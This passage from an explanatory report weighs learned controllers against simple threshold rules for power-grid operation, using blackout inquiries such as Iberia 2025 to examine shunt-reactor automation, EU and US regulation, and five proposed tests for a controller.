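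The comparison leaves out human operators and simple written rules, such as reconnecting any line that is safe to reconnect. It also cannot show whether learning is needed, because on a 14-substation grid the reference controller did slightly better by simulating every option. A trained program is useful mainly where the grid is too large to simulate every option in time, and Liu and Tian say they did not test larger networks. They also list as untested errors in measurements and models, communication delays, varying protection settings and conditions unlike the training data. Inquiries have found most of these in real blackouts.

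Grid2Op also does not model frequency, oscillations or generators that disconnect on high voltage. Spain's whole collapse took about 90 seconds, less than one Grid2Op time step. Both papers are therefore evidence about slow overloads like the one in Ohio, when operators had an hour to act, but not about the fast events that give the strongest reason to automate.

### The case for learned control and the case against

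The need for speed is a reason to automate a grid decision, but the case for a learned controller also requires a problem too complicated for a written rule. In the Spanish blackout, operators had about 78 seconds, roughly the time they needed to notice the voltage rise and connect one reactor. Automation could have acted sooner, but a relay with a fixed limit is faster than any trained program.

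Choosing between many combinations of actions is one such problem. If operators can switch any of 100 devices and need the best pair, there are 4,950 pairs to compare. At one second per simulation, one computer would need about 83 minutes to test them all, but operators have only 30 minutes to restore N-1 security. A trained program could pick the 50 most promising pairs almost at once, and the computer could simulate those in under a minute. ERCOT describes a real version of this problem. Its search for the cheapest secure operating point takes so much computing that it has to limit its real-time studies, and it thinks machine learning might allow a broader range.

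This is a strong argument for a learned adviser because its errors do limited harm. If the program overlooks the best pair, operators get a worse suggestion, but the simulation still rejects dangerous ones as long as the grid model is right.

The operators' lack of a wide view is a weaker argument for a learned controller. In 2003 and 2011, control rooms could not see trips on neighbouring grids. A trained program can read data from thousands of substations, but only if companies share it. It could also make bad data harder to notice than older software does. When one line had the wrong status in 2003, MISO's state estimator could not find a good solution, and an analyst noticed. A neural network given the same data would normally produce an answer that looked like any other.

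The main argument against learned control is that the inquiries found records and models to be weakest in the situations where a controller would matter most. The inquiries into the 2011 and Wyoming blackouts both found wrong or missing values in control-room models, so a controller trained on such models would learn to run a grid that differs from the real one. Spain's system operator also did not know every plant's protection settings.

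New kinds of failure are even harder for a learned controller to handle. ENTSO-E describes the Iberian blackout as the first of its kind because overvoltage caused it. EPRI found that Spain had repeatedly exceeded its voltage limits in earlier years. Records up to 27 April 2025, the day before the blackout, would therefore have included many cases of high voltage but no national collapse, and a program trained on them might have learned that high voltage was tolerable.

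Engineers who write rules share this blind spot, and Spain's limit of 435 kilovolts is an example. Training a controller on invented cases, such as plants that trip too early, would help, but designers can include only failures that somebody has thought of. An outsider can read "435 kilovolts" in a written rule and object to it before anything goes wrong, but finding the same mistake in a trained program requires running the right test.

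### Operators' positions and current rules

Grid operators who have written about machine learning mostly want it to advise them. ERCOT expects it to give control-room staff faster information and recommendations, including advice from language models on when to shed load in an emergency. ERCOT also suggests training a model to find where an oscillation starts, which coordinators struggled to do during the 2019 oscillation that began in Florida. It says adoption has been slow partly because it is hard to explain what the models do, and it describes much of its own data as incomplete, inconsistent and hard to access.

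CIGRE, the international association of grid engineers, set up a working group on the subject in 2022. The group finished its work in mid-2024 with a guide for system operators, which presents machine learning partly as a way to deal with too much data and the growing mental load on control-room staff.

US federal advice on this is voluntary. *CISA's AI Guidance to Power Plants* (Wills) summarises the government cybersecurity agency's principles for using AI in the computers that run physical equipment. They begin with understanding the technology and considering whether a task needs it. The guidance itself also advises against letting language models make safety decisions. ERCOT's idea is compatible with that only if the operator makes the decision, which is doubtful if the AI's advice arrives only seconds before the operator must act. NERC's cybersecurity standards are binding, but they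 protect computer systems from attack and do not test whether a controller makes good decisions. ERCOT thinks some definitions in those standards may need revising before operators can use cloud computing for this work.

The EU's AI Act goes further and classes AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in running the electricity supply. Suppliers of such systems must manage risks, check training data, keep logs and allow for human oversight. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027.

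The Act's preamble describes a safety component as one that directly protects infrastructure or people but is not needed for the system to function. A learned controller that switched reactors to prevent overvoltage would probably count. One that scheduled power stations might not, although the Spanish government's committee found that the schedule for 28 April provided too little voltage control. Regulators may therefore impose the strictest duties on the reactor controller but not on the scheduling controller, even if its schedule leaves the reactor controller with too few options.

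Europe also has no common standard for the operators a controller would assist. EPRI notes that no European rule requires simulator-based training or certification for grid operators, whereas North America certifies them. A regulator could check whether a controller performs as well as an operator by testing both on the same simulated events.

In March 2026, Spain's regulator, CNMC, warned that very detailed regulation can delay necessary changes and become a pretext for not complying. That is a reason for rules on learned controllers to specify what a controller must achieve and how to test it, without prescribing the method.

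### Automating Spain's shunt reactors

The Iberian panel's recommendation on shunt reactors does not require a learned controller in either of two published summaries. Power Magazine summarises it as a call for system operators to implement automatic control. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) gives a milder version, in which operators should analyse such situations in detail and consider a common European approach. If the milder version is closer to the text, the Iberian panel asked for much the same study as the panel on the 2024 Balkan outage, which had already told operators to investigate automatic switching.

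A threshold rule for a reactor needs a voltage for connecting it, a lower voltage for disconnecting it, and a delay. Suppose a reactor absorbs 150 megavars and the voltage nearby changes by one kilovolt for every 27 megavars, as it did near Granada. Connecting the reactor lowers the voltage by about 5.6 kilovolts. If the rule connected it at 420 kilovolts and disconnected it at 418, this drop would trigger disconnection, and the reactor would keep switching on and off. Disconnecting it at 405 kilovolts avoids this.

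The delay keeps oscillations from triggering the rule. In the slower of the two on 28 April, each cycle took five seconds, so a voltage swinging around the threshold would have stayed above it for only about two and a half seconds at a time, too briefly to trigger a rule with a ten-second delay.

At Olmedilla, the rule would have connected one reactor at 12:32:37 and a second 22 seconds later.

| Time | Voltage at Olmedilla with the rule | Action |
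|---|---|---|
| 12:32:27 | 420 kilovolts | Ten-second delay starts |
| 12:32:37 | 422.6, falling to 417 | First reactor connects |
| 12:32:49 | 420 again | Delay starts again |
| 12:32:59 | 422.6, falling to 417 | Second reactor connects |

The rule would have kept the voltage at Olmedilla below 423 kilovolts, but it reached 428 by 12:32:57. This estimate again assumes that the voltage rose steadily, and also that two idle reactors were in the right place.

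Even so, this rule would not have prevented the first large loss of generation, because the transformer near Granada tripped when the 400-kilovolt grid there was just under 418 kilovolts, below the rule's threshold of 420. A better rule would also respond to the speed of the rise, such as an increase of five kilovolts in the averaged voltage within 30 seconds. The voltage at Olmedilla would have met that condition about 19 seconds after the rise began. Enlit reports that the panel similarly wants operators to allow for rapid voltage changes in their reserves and alarm settings.

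Unlike this rule, a learned policy could use voltage readings from across the country, anticipate the effect of a scheduled drop in solar output and choose the best-placed reactors. It might also switch less often. EPRI counted more than a hundred manual switching actions that affected voltage that morning, and warned that so many can make it hard for operators to follow the state of the grid.

The learned policy would also need a realistic model of when plants disconnect. Before the blackout, a designer would reasonably have assumed that plants stayed connected up to the voltages set in the rules. A policy trained on that model would have treated 425 kilovolts as harmless and might have left reactors idle to reduce wear. The threshold rule uses less information about the grid, but it also depends less on whether plants follow the rules.

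| | Threshold rule | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Information needed | Voltage at its own substation | Voltages, flows and schedules from many places |
| If communications fail | Keeps working | Needs a fallback |
| Acts before the voltage rises | No | Possibly |
| Coordinates many reactors | Only through different delays | Yes |
| How an outsider checks it | Reads the settings | Runs many tests |
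| Likely mistake | A threshold set too high | Wrong assumptions in the training model |

Neither would remove the need for plants that adjust their reactive power continuously. Red Eléctrica argued that the reactors and capacitors worked correctly on 28 April but, as static devices, could not replace the dynamic control that some power stations failed to provide. A reactor adds its absorption in one fixed block, so it could not have followed the changes of the last two seconds. But this does not explain why 42% of the reactors' capacity was idle when the voltage began to rise.

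Spain is also buying equipment that can make finer adjustments. MITECO, the ministry responsible for energy, announced a change to the grid plan with 51 measures, including 20 new reactors, eight magnetically controlled reactors for more precise voltage control, and four electronic compensators. The ministry expects them to take over work that gas-fired stations now do. Such devices usually use a short formula to set their reactive power from the voltage, which leaves less for a learned policy to improve.

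The best arrangement is for a threshold rule to switch reactors while a learned adviser works an hour or more ahead. The adviser could recommend how many reactors to keep free in each region, and operators would have time to disagree with its advice.

### Tests before a controller acts

The failures in the inquiries suggest five tests for any learned controller, including one that only advises.

| Test | Failure behind it | What the controller has to show |
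|---|---|---|
| Replay of past events | Ohio 2003, Iberia 2025 | Sound actions using the data that the control room had, errors included |
| Advice-only trial | Wyoming 2025, where staff had learned to discount unsolved cases | Few false warnings and no dangerous advice over many real events |
| Self-reported failure | FirstEnergy's alarms, silent for 88 minutes | An alert when it stops, or when conditions differ from its training |
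| Safe fallback | Spain's direct-current link, which kept exporting power | A tested state to return to when data or communications fail |
| Synchronised logs | Missing fault records and unsynchronised clocks | A time-stamped record of every input, option and action |

Replaying a past blackout is a useful test of a controller only if its designers kept that event out of the training data. The test should also include near misses and ordinary days, because a controller that ordered load shedding on every hot afternoon would prevent the 2003 blackout in a replay but cut off customers needlessly on other days. A replay of the Iberian blackout needs a simulator that includes frequency, oscillations and overvoltage trips. Because the plants' fault records are missing, engineers would have to test whether the controller coped with a range of possible protection settings.

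An advice-only trial takes longer than most companies would like. Suppose a situation difficult enough to test the controller arises twice a week. To show with 95% confidence that the controller gives dangerous advice in fewer than 1% of these situations, operators would need to observe about 300 of them without any dangerous advice, which would take nearly three years. Regulators could shorten the trial by combining results from several grids, if the controllers and the grids were similar enough.

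The trial also has to measure what operators do with the advice. If they accept every recommendation without checking it, the controller is in effect acting alone. Supervisors could insert a few deliberately wrong recommendations during training sessions and count how many the operators catch.

The fallback needs as much thought as the controller. If the controller only advises operators, doing nothing is a safe fallback because the operators carry on without it. For a controller that switches reactors, a better fallback is the local threshold rule, which needs no communications. Engineers should test this fallback by cutting the controller's data link on a quiet day.

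A learned controller would have no written setting for investigators to check, but good logs could make other parts of their work easier. Investigators could run the same version of the controller on the same readings to see whether it makes the same choice, then correct one false reading and run it again. They cannot repeat an operator's decision this way, because the operator now knows the outcome. Companies would have to keep every version of the controller they had used, along with its inputs.
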